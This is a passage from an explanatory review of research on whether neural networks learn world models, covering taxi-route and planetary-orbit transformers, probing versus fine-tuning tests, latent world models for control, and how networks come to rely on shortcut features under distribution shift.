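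Suppose one driver goes a block east and then a block north, while another goes north and then east. Both reach the same corner, so the same directions are possible for both from there. If a model allows "north, north, west" after the first route but not after the second, it does not treat the two routes as leading to the same place.

A third driver stops one block further east. All four directions are open there too, but the street to the east ends at a river after two more blocks. A model that confuses this corner with the first one can still give a legal next turn. The mistake only shows up in a longer continuation, such as "east, east, east", which is possible from the first corner but not from the third driver's corner.

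Earlier tests mostly checked whether the model's next move was legal. A model that allows exactly the legal moves in every state has recovered the whole world, but a model can make legal moves nearly all the time without any information about the state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

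They therefore compare longer continuations, and count one as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%. For two sequences that reach the same state, the compression score is 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. Two sequences that reach different states get two scores. Distinction recall is the share of the real differences between the states that the model reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the differences produced by the model that are real.

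### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on journeys through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The endpoints came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes between them. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes.

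On new pairs of endpoints, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal turns that still left a valid route to the destination.

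| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe accuracy for current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
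| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The first two models handled detours very poorly, which neither the legality of their turns nor the probe's accuracy had predicted. Detours are a distribution shift for these models, because a route with a wrong turn is no longer a shortest route. The third model handled detours well, possibly because its training data included many wandering routes.

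The first two models have low distinction recall partly because of their training task. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal but roundabout turn, so it would miss many of the real differences between states. The training task doesn't explain the low compression scores, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination is the same however the driver got there. But the model trained on random routes failed the compression test half the time and still handled most detours, so failing that test doesn't always lead to bad routes.

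Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the third model's directions. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of endpoints and used an algorithm that added real streets wherever it could and invented others only when the directions required them. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from valid routes in which they had randomly changed directions at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model was not just making occasional mistakes with a correct map.

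Training data made a similar difference between two Othello models from the earlier work by Li and colleagues. The model trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The model trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed immediately after a detour.

They also tested eight language models on puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the order completely. But when two sets of clues left the same seating orders open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, so its compression score was 0.21. The best score among the eight models was 0.53. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

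### Learning a new task from a few examples

The taxi study tested models on the task they were trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn when they are fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a new task. Someone who understands a system can draw correct conclusions about it from little data. Similarly, a network that has learned a world model should, when fine-tuned on only a few examples, learn a function of the world's state. They call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes discussed so far, which read a network's activations, it changes the network's weights.

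For a world with a finite number of states, the test works as follows:

1. Give every state a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that all inputs that lead to the same state have the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled inputs.
3. Record the copy's predictions on other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 fine-tuned copies in total.

Two measures summarise the predictions:

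respecting state = probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction

distinguishing state = 1 − probability that two inputs in different states get the same prediction

A model that always predicts 1 gives the same prediction to all inputs in the same state but doesn't distinguish between states, so both measures are necessary. Because the labels are random, two different states share a label half the time, and even a perfect learner would reach only about 0.5 on the second measure. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

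### Orbits and the law of gravity

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues tests whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits also learns Newton's laws. Kepler described these orbits accurately as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with laws that also apply to many other problems.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. It received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and predicted the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

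In Newtonian mechanics the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These quantities are continuous, so the researchers used a general version of their test. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the model on simple functions of the state and compared their predictions with those of a reference model that received the true state. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

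They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which is

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they provided the true force at 1% of the time points. The model's predictions at the other points were poor. A very simple method that averaged the forces at the two most similar known states did well with the same amount of data, so the task was feasible for a learner that had the right state.

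For a larger test, they fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits given numbers, to describe its force predictions. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance. When the predictions came from a model that received the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

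Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The formulas are better evidence that the predictions were wrong than that the network contains five laws, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, even for numbers that follow no simple rule. In that case, it may return a different formula for each sample.

### Boards with the same legal moves

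The researchers also tested five kinds of network on two worlds with a finite number of states. One was Othello, and the other was a line of up to five positions on which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put. The networks' top predictions were always legal on the five-position line and legal about 90% of the time in Othello.

On the line, the scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, pretraining didn't help the transformer:

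| Transformer on Othello | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Pretrained on Othello games | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Pretraining improved the first score for the other four kinds of network, but it lowered the second for all five.

To find out what the networks had learned instead, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned some of them to predict the whole board. The predicted boards often had errors, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. This suggested that the networks group together boards that have the same legal moves, which is all that next-move prediction requires. The researchers checked this by comparing pairs of different boards. For every network, fine-tuned copies were more likely to make the same prediction for two boards with the same legal moves than for two with different legal moves.

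Some of this could have another cause. Each whole board had a random label, but a network that represents the board square by square, as Othello-GPT does, will tend to make similar predictions for boards that differ in only a square or two. It would score badly on distinguishing state even if it represented the board perfectly. Boards with the same legal moves are also likely to be more alike overall. However, this doesn't explain the low scores for respecting state, which come from comparing different move sequences that lead to the same board.

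Networks with better scores also did better when fine-tuned to answer three natural questions about the board, such as which player has more discs.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on heuristics that are specific to their training task and don't carry over to new ones. They cite a 2024 LessWrong forum post in which jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Rager reached a related conclusion by examining the internals of Othello-GPT. According to the post, the model computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules. For example, one rule might apply when a player has just moved to a particular square and the next two squares in the row hold an opposing disc and then one of the player's own. Under that rule, the opposing disc changes colour.

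This account is compatible with the results of the probes and interventions on Othello-GPT. Enough local rules can produce the correct board in almost every ordinary game, and the later layers can use that board to choose legal moves. The rules would fail in unusual games if those games contained patterns that no rule covers.

An Othello model trained on random games passed the 2024 tests, while similar models did badly on the 2025 tests. These results are compatible because the 2024 tests only required the model to continue the game correctly, whereas the 2025 tests measured how models learn unrelated functions of the board. A model can continue a game correctly after any detour without being a good starting point for learning those functions.

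### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it is meant to measure

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network, so the test itself may cause a later failure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the pretrained network frozen and fitted a linear probe to its activations. They then tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits whose parameters, such as the mass of the star, lay outside the pretraining range.

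| Method for predicting force | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The correlation after full fine-tuning varied a great deal, with a reported spread of ±0.35, compared with ±0.02 for the frozen probe.

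Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had changed the weights in the network's deeper layers by about 10%, but the activations there had become very different. Among the units whose weights had changed most, the best correlation with a planet's speed or distance from the sun had dropped by about 0.15, while the best correlation with mass had not changed. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. When a network can fit the examples with a shortcut, gradient descent need not preserve the features needed for other data.

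The narrow data could explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system, which has only one sun. But a single star mass can't be the reason for the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained them after fine-tuning on thousands of solar systems, with star masses drawn from 0.5 to 5 times that of the sun. Fine-tuning may have damaged the representation in that case too.

The evidence from other systems is mixed. Internò and colleagues also tried to recover total internal energy from networks that simulate fluids, and fine-tuning did little harm in two cases. In a turbulent layer of gas, the correlation was 0.83 with the frozen probe and 0.81 after full fine-tuning. For the outer layers of a red supergiant star, the average error was 18% with the frozen probe and 21% after full fine-tuning.

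In the third system, a supernova, the pretrained network was bad at predicting the explosion itself. The frozen probe had an error of 140% and a correlation of about 0.2, but full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18% and raised the correlation to 0.71. The network had evidently learned the energy from the new labels during fine-tuning, so good results after fine-tuning can be as misleading as bad ones about what a network learned in pretraining.

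The frozen probe also has weaknesses. Its predictions can have a correlation of 0.91 with the true values and still be the wrong size, and the average error was about a quarter. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the probe's output, they found a 1/r² term added to another expression in the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². Their table for the orbit task also doesn't include an untrained network for comparison, which matters because a linear probe can do well on random features. But the raw-input result shows that the force is not a linear function of the positions, and the transfer to new parameters is stronger evidence than a score on familiar orbits would have been.

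### Changing what the transformer tends to learn

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original network failed to learn Newton's law. They identify three causes and propose a change for each.

The first is the rounding of coordinates. Each of the 7,000 possible values was a separate token with its own randomly initialised vector, so the network had to learn from the data that value 3,000 is next to value 3,001. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the published model's token vectors and got an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit represented by these vectors looked like four fuzzy clouds. Distances are difficult to compute from such a coarse representation, and the network needs them to compute the force.

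In simpler experiments with sine waves, they found that the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33/D^1.15

where V is the number of possible values and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling V therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. Reducing V helped much more than making the vectors longer. Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that it doesn't need to learn a map at all.

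When a network predicts positions as ordinary numbers, small errors also accumulate, because it adds each prediction to its input before making the next. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Rounding limits this because every prediction has to be one of the allowed values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than those that used tokens, whatever the size of the training set.

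These two changes gave accurate predictions, but not yet a Newtonian model. The third change was to limit how much of the past the network could see:

| Linear probe target | 100 past positions | 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.999 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | R² ≈ 0.998 | R² ≈ 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with the long history Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. They call the one with the short history Newtonian, because it seems to compute the force at each step. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

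It makes sense that two positions should be enough to bring out the force. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + Δt²·(acceleration)

The network already has the two positions, so it only needs to calculate the acceleration. In these simulations the star's pull was the same in every orbit, so acceleration and force depended only on the planet's position. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the network would learn how force depends on mass, which most of the strange formulas from the earlier study got wrong.

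The two kinds of network should behave differently if a passing object knocks a planet onto a new orbit. A Newtonian network could continue from the latest two positions, while a Keplerian one would fit a single ellipse to points from both orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian networks generalise better to unfamiliar cases like this. Their evidence that the networks represent forces or ellipses comes from linear probes, and they did not intervene on these representations to check whether the networks use them.

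### Why both sides can be right

The inductive bias probe measures what a network learns from a few new labels when all its weights can change. The frozen probe measures whether a quantity is linearly decodable before any weights change. A network can pass the frozen probe and fail the inductive bias probe. In the two-number network for coloured shapes, for example, shape is perfectly decodable before fine-tuning. But if we fine-tune the network to detect squares using only red squares and blue circles, it will probably rely on colour, because colour has the larger number. It will then mistake red circles for squares.

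The orbit network may likewise encode something close to the force, as the frozen probe suggests, without using it to learn a new task. If so, Internò and colleagues are right that failure after fine-tuning doesn't show that the physics was absent, and Vafa and colleagues are right that the physics doesn't guide what the network learns next, which is what matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune it. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the original network's map of space was poor in any case, and that other design choices would have produced a better one.

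Neither test establishes how the original network predicts orbits. The frozen probe doesn't show that the network uses the force, and the fine-tuned copies are different networks. A more direct test would be to edit the force encoded in the frozen network and check whether the predicted motion of the planet changes to match.

### World models that control agents

Some agents choose actions using a learned world model. An encoder turns each observation into a vector, called a latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Researchers usually judge such agents by the reward they earn. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) also checked whether the world model's predictions were right.

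They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. The latent state must preserve all the information in the true state, and predicting must agree with waiting and looking:

predicted latent state after action a = encoding of the true state after action a

They measure the second condition with latent rollout consistency. The model predicts many steps ahead from a starting point and a list of actions, without new observations, and they compute R² between the predicted latent state and the encoding of what actually happened.

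A preliminary experiment shows why probes can't replace this measure. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the predictions of a perfect simulator of CartPole, a task in which an agent swings up a pole on a moving cart and balances it. Probes still recovered the state with an R² of 1 because the encoding had not changed, but both reward and rollout consistency fell.

They then tested three existing systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on CartPole and two other simple control tasks. Some versions received the true state and others received images. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so in one experiment they also provided the true velocities at the start. Some results for CartPole were:

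| System and input | Consistency, 10 steps | Consistency, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

When given images instead of the true state, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward, although its predictions 30 steps ahead were almost useless. LeWM's predictions were far better, but it earned much less reward. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learn from rewards and train other components that help choose actions, so they can act well without accurate long-range predictions. LeWM learns only to predict, and a separate planner uses its predictions to search for actions, so its performance depends on how good they are. Swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps, which would explain why good predictions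 that far ahead were not enough.

Velocities were only part of the problem. LeWM also received the true state after it had passed through one to three layers of a reversible nonlinear transformation, which loses no information. It solved the task with one layer but not with two.

The test data came from random actions, chosen to cover a wide range of states. A trained agent mostly visits other states, so a low consistency score may partly reflect unfamiliar situations. Inconsistency in those situations may not matter for reward on the usual task, but it would if the task changed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control requires an accurate world model, and don't claim that all such models fail in this way.

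Changes in appearance can also defeat a planner even when the physics stays the same. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested three world models on Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The models were LeWM, PLDM, which also learns its own latent states, and DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image encoder. The researchers changed one visual feature at a time and measured how often planning succeeded:

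| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Size of the block | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |

A new background colour has no effect on how the block moves, yet it made LeWM and PLDM fail in most cases they had previously solved. A new agent shape did not affect PLDM. DINO-WM's success rate fell less, but it was already low.

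The starting rates in this test are much lower than the 94%, 78% and 92% that the same three models reached in the paper's main comparison on Push-T, so the drops are more informative than the rates themselves. The rates after a change are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 trials each, so differences of a few points mean little.

Maes and colleagues also checked whether prediction errors could indicate that a plan would fail. For LeWM and PLDM, the errors grew as the data became less like the training data, but at each level of shift the errors were about as large for successful plans as for failed ones.

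## Which learned features a model relies on when the data change

When a new background colour makes a planner fail, as in the experiments by Maes and colleagues, the network's early layers may have failed to compute the block's position in the new images. Or they may have computed it correctly, while the later layers relied on something else that changed with the background. The second fault should be easier to fix, because the network already computes the block's position.

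Suppose a true feature a and a shortcut b can each be +1 or −1. The right answer is always the sign of a, and a and b agree in 95% of training cases. If the network answers with the sign of the readout a + 2b, it is right whenever a and b agree and wrong whenever they disagree. For example, a = +1 and b = −1 gives −1. The network scores 95% in training and 0% on the cases where a and b disagree. The readout 2a would score 100% on both, using the same representation. A probe for a would be perfectly accurate with either readout.

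Training can arrive at the worse readout because gradient descent responds to a feature's size as well as its reliability. In the two-number network for coloured shapes, the colour number is twice as large as the shape number, so the activations are (a, 2b). If the readout's weights start at zero and it is trained with the usual logistic loss, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of the right answer and the activation. This average is 1 for a and 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8 for 2b. After one step, the readout is proportional to a + 3.6b, so the colour shortcut determines every answer.

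In this small example, further training corrects the mistake. Most of the remaining error soon comes from the 5% of cases where the features disagree, and training on those cases raises the weight on a and lowers the weight on b. But a large network can also remove the error by memorising those cases, after which the training data no longer favour a. If a and b always agree, the training data contain no such cases to learn from.

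### Features that training ignores

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied competition between features using pictures whose features they controlled. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained networks to name one of the three features while the other two varied independently, then fitted linear probes to the later layers for all three.

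The feature that a network had learned to classify was easier to decode from that network than from an untrained copy, unless a probe could already decode it perfectly from the untrained copy. The other two features were harder to decode after training but stayed above chance, so the networks kept some information that their task did not require.

Next, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on data in which two features, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one feature was always much more decodable than the other. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted every label.

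Another experiment tested whether a network relies more on a feature that is easy to compute or on one that predicts the label more reliably. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other half contained a hard one, which needs several layers. A small network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

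The hard feature could be reliably decoded only when the network used it, and nonlinear probes recovered little more. An unused feature can therefore be missing from the representation, and then no new readout will help. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), inspired by these experiments, adds learning order and a feature's position to the known influences on learned representations.

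### From representing a feature to preferring it

Researchers say that a model prefers one feature over another if its answers follow that feature after training on data where both predict the label. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much text a language model needs before it prefers grammatical features to superficial ones. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

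The researchers built 20 ambiguous tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the negative ones had neither. After fine-tuning a model on such sentences, they tested it on sentences with only one of the two features. They scored each model from −1, if it always followed the surface feature, to 1, if it always followed the linguistic feature.

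Before this, they checked that the models could represent each feature by fine-tuning them on unambiguous examples and testing them on sentences built from different templates. Nearly all the models passed, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly on two of the linguistic features. Yet every model except the public one showed a clear overall preference for surface features.

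Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones where only the linguistic rule gave the right label. The more text a model had seen in pretraining, the fewer of these it needed:

| Pretraining text | Share of clarifying sentences at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | did not fully take over even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
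| 1 billion words | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion words | partly, with none |

With 10,000 training sentences, 0.1% is only ten. The public model sometimes needed no clarifying sentences. It usually followed the grammatical feature even when the presence of "the" predicted every label. But in other tasks it often followed the surface feature, especially when that feature was title case.

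Fine-tuning is a looser test of whether a model represents a feature than a linear probe, because it can change the features it is meant to detect. Only one model was trained on more than a billion words, and its text came from more sources, so the results don't establish that a model needs 30 billion words to prefer the linguistic rule. They still clearly show that a model can represent a feature without preferring it, since models that could learn the linguistic rule from unambiguous examples mostly ignored it when a surface rule also worked.

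Models also favour some features over others when they learn from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) compared two versions of GPT-3 and found that both usually relied on sentiment rather than sentence length when either could explain the examples. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the original model tended to rely on shallow cues such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to rely on meaning. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison suggests that training after pretraining can also change which features a model favours.

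### Retraining only the last layer

If the useful feature is present but the readout gives it too little weight, replacing the readout should repair the network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tests this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Bird and background match in 95% of the training pictures. The standard score is worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

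A network trained on pictures in which bird and background always matched had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5% on the grey pictures. The first network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well, but it relied more on the background when the two conflicted.

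For the repair, they trained a network in the normal way, then replaced its last layer with a new one fitted by logistic regression. They fitted the new layer on held-out examples with equal numbers from every group, so the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

| Task and shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
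|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type; background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour; gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences; words such as "no" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments; groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These scores were comparable to those of the best methods at the time, which used information about the groups to train the whole network. The repair lowered average accuracy on all four tasks because the shortcut helps on data like the training data.

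The networks in the table had all been pretrained on other data, which may have supplied the useful features. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image below. The lower image determined the label, but the digit was a shortcut because it matched the label in all or most of the training pictures. When it matched in all of them, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new readout could still identify the lower image with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit failed to match the label in 1% of the training pictures, the new readout was nearly as accurate as possible even for the photographs. The representation therefore missed the harder feature only when that feature was much harder than the shortcut and the training data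 contained no exceptions to the shortcut.

Besides shortcuts, a shift can involve a new kind of picture. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, trained an image network on several domains, such as photographs and drawings, and tested it on a domain it had not seen. They then froze the network and fitted a new last layer with labelled examples from all the domains, including the new one. They called this "cheating" because a model normally has no access to the new domain, but they still tested on pictures not used to fit the layer.

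The new layer raised accuracy by about 10 to 15% over the best existing methods. It usually did about as well as retraining the whole network with the same extra data, though it fell about 5% short on a few domains. The same procedure did not work reliably on the network before it was trained on these domains, so ordinary training had helped produce features that were useful in a domain it never included.

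Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried to find a good readout without labels from the new domain. Their method shifts and rescales the activations so that every training domain has the same mean and the same spread in all directions, then fits one readout to all of them. For an unseen domain, it uses the average rescaling, and a constraint on the readout keeps the domain's mean from affecting the answer. The method matched or beat earlier ones.

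These experiments support the claim that if the useful feature is linearly decodable on the new data, a modest number of suitable labelled examples is enough to fit a readout that generalises. In the example with a and b, one labelled case where they differ is enough to rule out a + 2b. Without such labelled examples, the model keeps its original readout and continues to make the same mistakes.

Even with suitable examples, retraining the last layer can be an incomplete repair. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data it could improve worst-group accuracy but left the model susceptible to shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit in a large image classifier. When shape and texture suggested different answers, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the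 time. Training a new last layer on pictures with altered texture raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Adjusting every weight gives a network more freedom to fit a new task, but can damage features it needs when the data change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a new last layer. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data (85% versus 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% versus 66%).

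A network with one feature and one readout weight shows how this happens. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced the feature x₁ + x₂. The readout multiplies this feature by a weight v, so the ideal value of v is 1. Fine-tuning starts with v at 2 and uses data in which x₂ is always zero.

If only v can change, it moves to 1 and the network is right for every input. If the feature can change too, gradient descent adjusts the coefficient of x₁ but not that of x₂, because x₂ is always zero in the training data and so has no effect on the error. Training stops when v is about 1.82 and the feature is 0.55x₁ + x₂. The output is x₁ + 1.82x₂, which is right on all the training data but 82% too large for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

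If v starts at 1, the error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. This suggests training the last layer first and then the whole network. In the experiments, models trained in that order were on average 1% more accurate on familiar data and 10% more accurate on shifted data than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. On shifted data, ordinary fine-tuning could still do better than training only the last layer when the pretrained features were poorer or the shift was small.

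The experiments by Internò and colleagues fit this pattern. Full fine-tuning did worse than a frozen probe on the orbits but better on the supernova, where the pretrained network was poor to begin with.

### Forecasts from how easily a feature can be extracted

A forecast of which features a model will rely on is useful only if it can be made before labelled data from the new distribution are available. When probes can decode two competing features, their accuracy alone cannot show which one the model will rely on.

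Probes found rich linguistic structure in pretrained models, but the models' behaviour after fine-tuning often suggested that they didn't rely on it. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) addressed this apparent contradiction in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. As *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes their explanation, a feature's influence on a model's decisions depends on how easily it can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it.

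This account fits the results of Warstadt and colleagues, since more pretraining could make grammatical features easier to extract, so that the model needs fewer clarifying sentences to favour them. Hermann and Lampinen also found that models preferred features that were easier to decode before training. In the example with a and b, probes for both features are perfect, but gradient descent finds b sooner because its activations are larger. Measuring how much effort a probe needs can therefore show differences between features that the probe's final accuracy does not.

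Lovering and colleagues note that they had not shown that making a feature easier to extract causes a model to rely on it more. Something else about pretraining might explain both. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make grammatical features easier to extract. Researchers could then test whether the model relies on those features more, as predicted.

### Test accuracy as a baseline

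Any forecast based on a network's internal structure should be compared with a much simpler one based on the model's accuracy on ordinary test data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data across many models. The correlation held for variants of two standard image collections, for satellite and wildlife pictures, and for estimating the pose of objects. It was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for classifying tissue samples from different hospitals.

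Models' accuracy on ordinary data can correlate strongly with their accuracy on shifted data even when they do worse on the shifted data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues cite a network that scored 98% on one image collection and 82% on another with similar classes. If other models lose accuracy in a regular way, their scores on the first collection can still predict their scores on the second.

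Test accuracy is most useful for predicting accuracy after a shift when comparing weak models with strong ones. Among models with similar test accuracy, differences after the shift must come from something else. The ranking can reverse when a change in training strengthens a shortcut or distorts a feature. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on familiar data and reduced it on shifted data, while retraining the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, reduced accuracy on familiar data and improved it for the worst groups. In Liao and Cao's small models, a measure based on interventions separated successes from failures, but the evidence came from only two tight clusters.

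### Geometric markers

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for measurements that could separate models with similar accuracy. For each class of images, such as dogs, they treated the activations in the layer before the readout as a cloud of points. They described the clouds by an effective dimension D, an effective radius R and a "utility" Ψ between 0 and 1, which is low when the network has compressed the clouds inefficiently. These are related by

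N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²))

where P is the number of classes. N is the number of randomly chosen dimensions in which a linear readout can still separate the classes at least half the time, so a low N means that they are easy to separate. With P = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 8 lowers N from about 56 to 44. Compressing the clouds into fewer dimensions thus makes the training classes easier to separate, but it may discard distinctions that another task needs.

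Chou and colleagues trained networks of five designs on ten classes of images, varying the settings. All reached at least 99% accuracy in training and between 88% and 95% on test images. They then froze each network and fitted a new readout to images of different classes. Networks with a lower D and Ψ on the original images generally did worse on the new classes. Both measures predicted this more consistently than the original test accuracy did.

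They then tested 20 published image classifiers, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher accuracy on the original task. For 14 of the classifiers, D and Ψ both favoured the same set of weights, and the results cover nine new datasets for each of these. Choosing by the markers gave the better weights in 92 of these 126 comparisons (73%), whereas Chou and colleagues report 37% for choosing by test accuracy.

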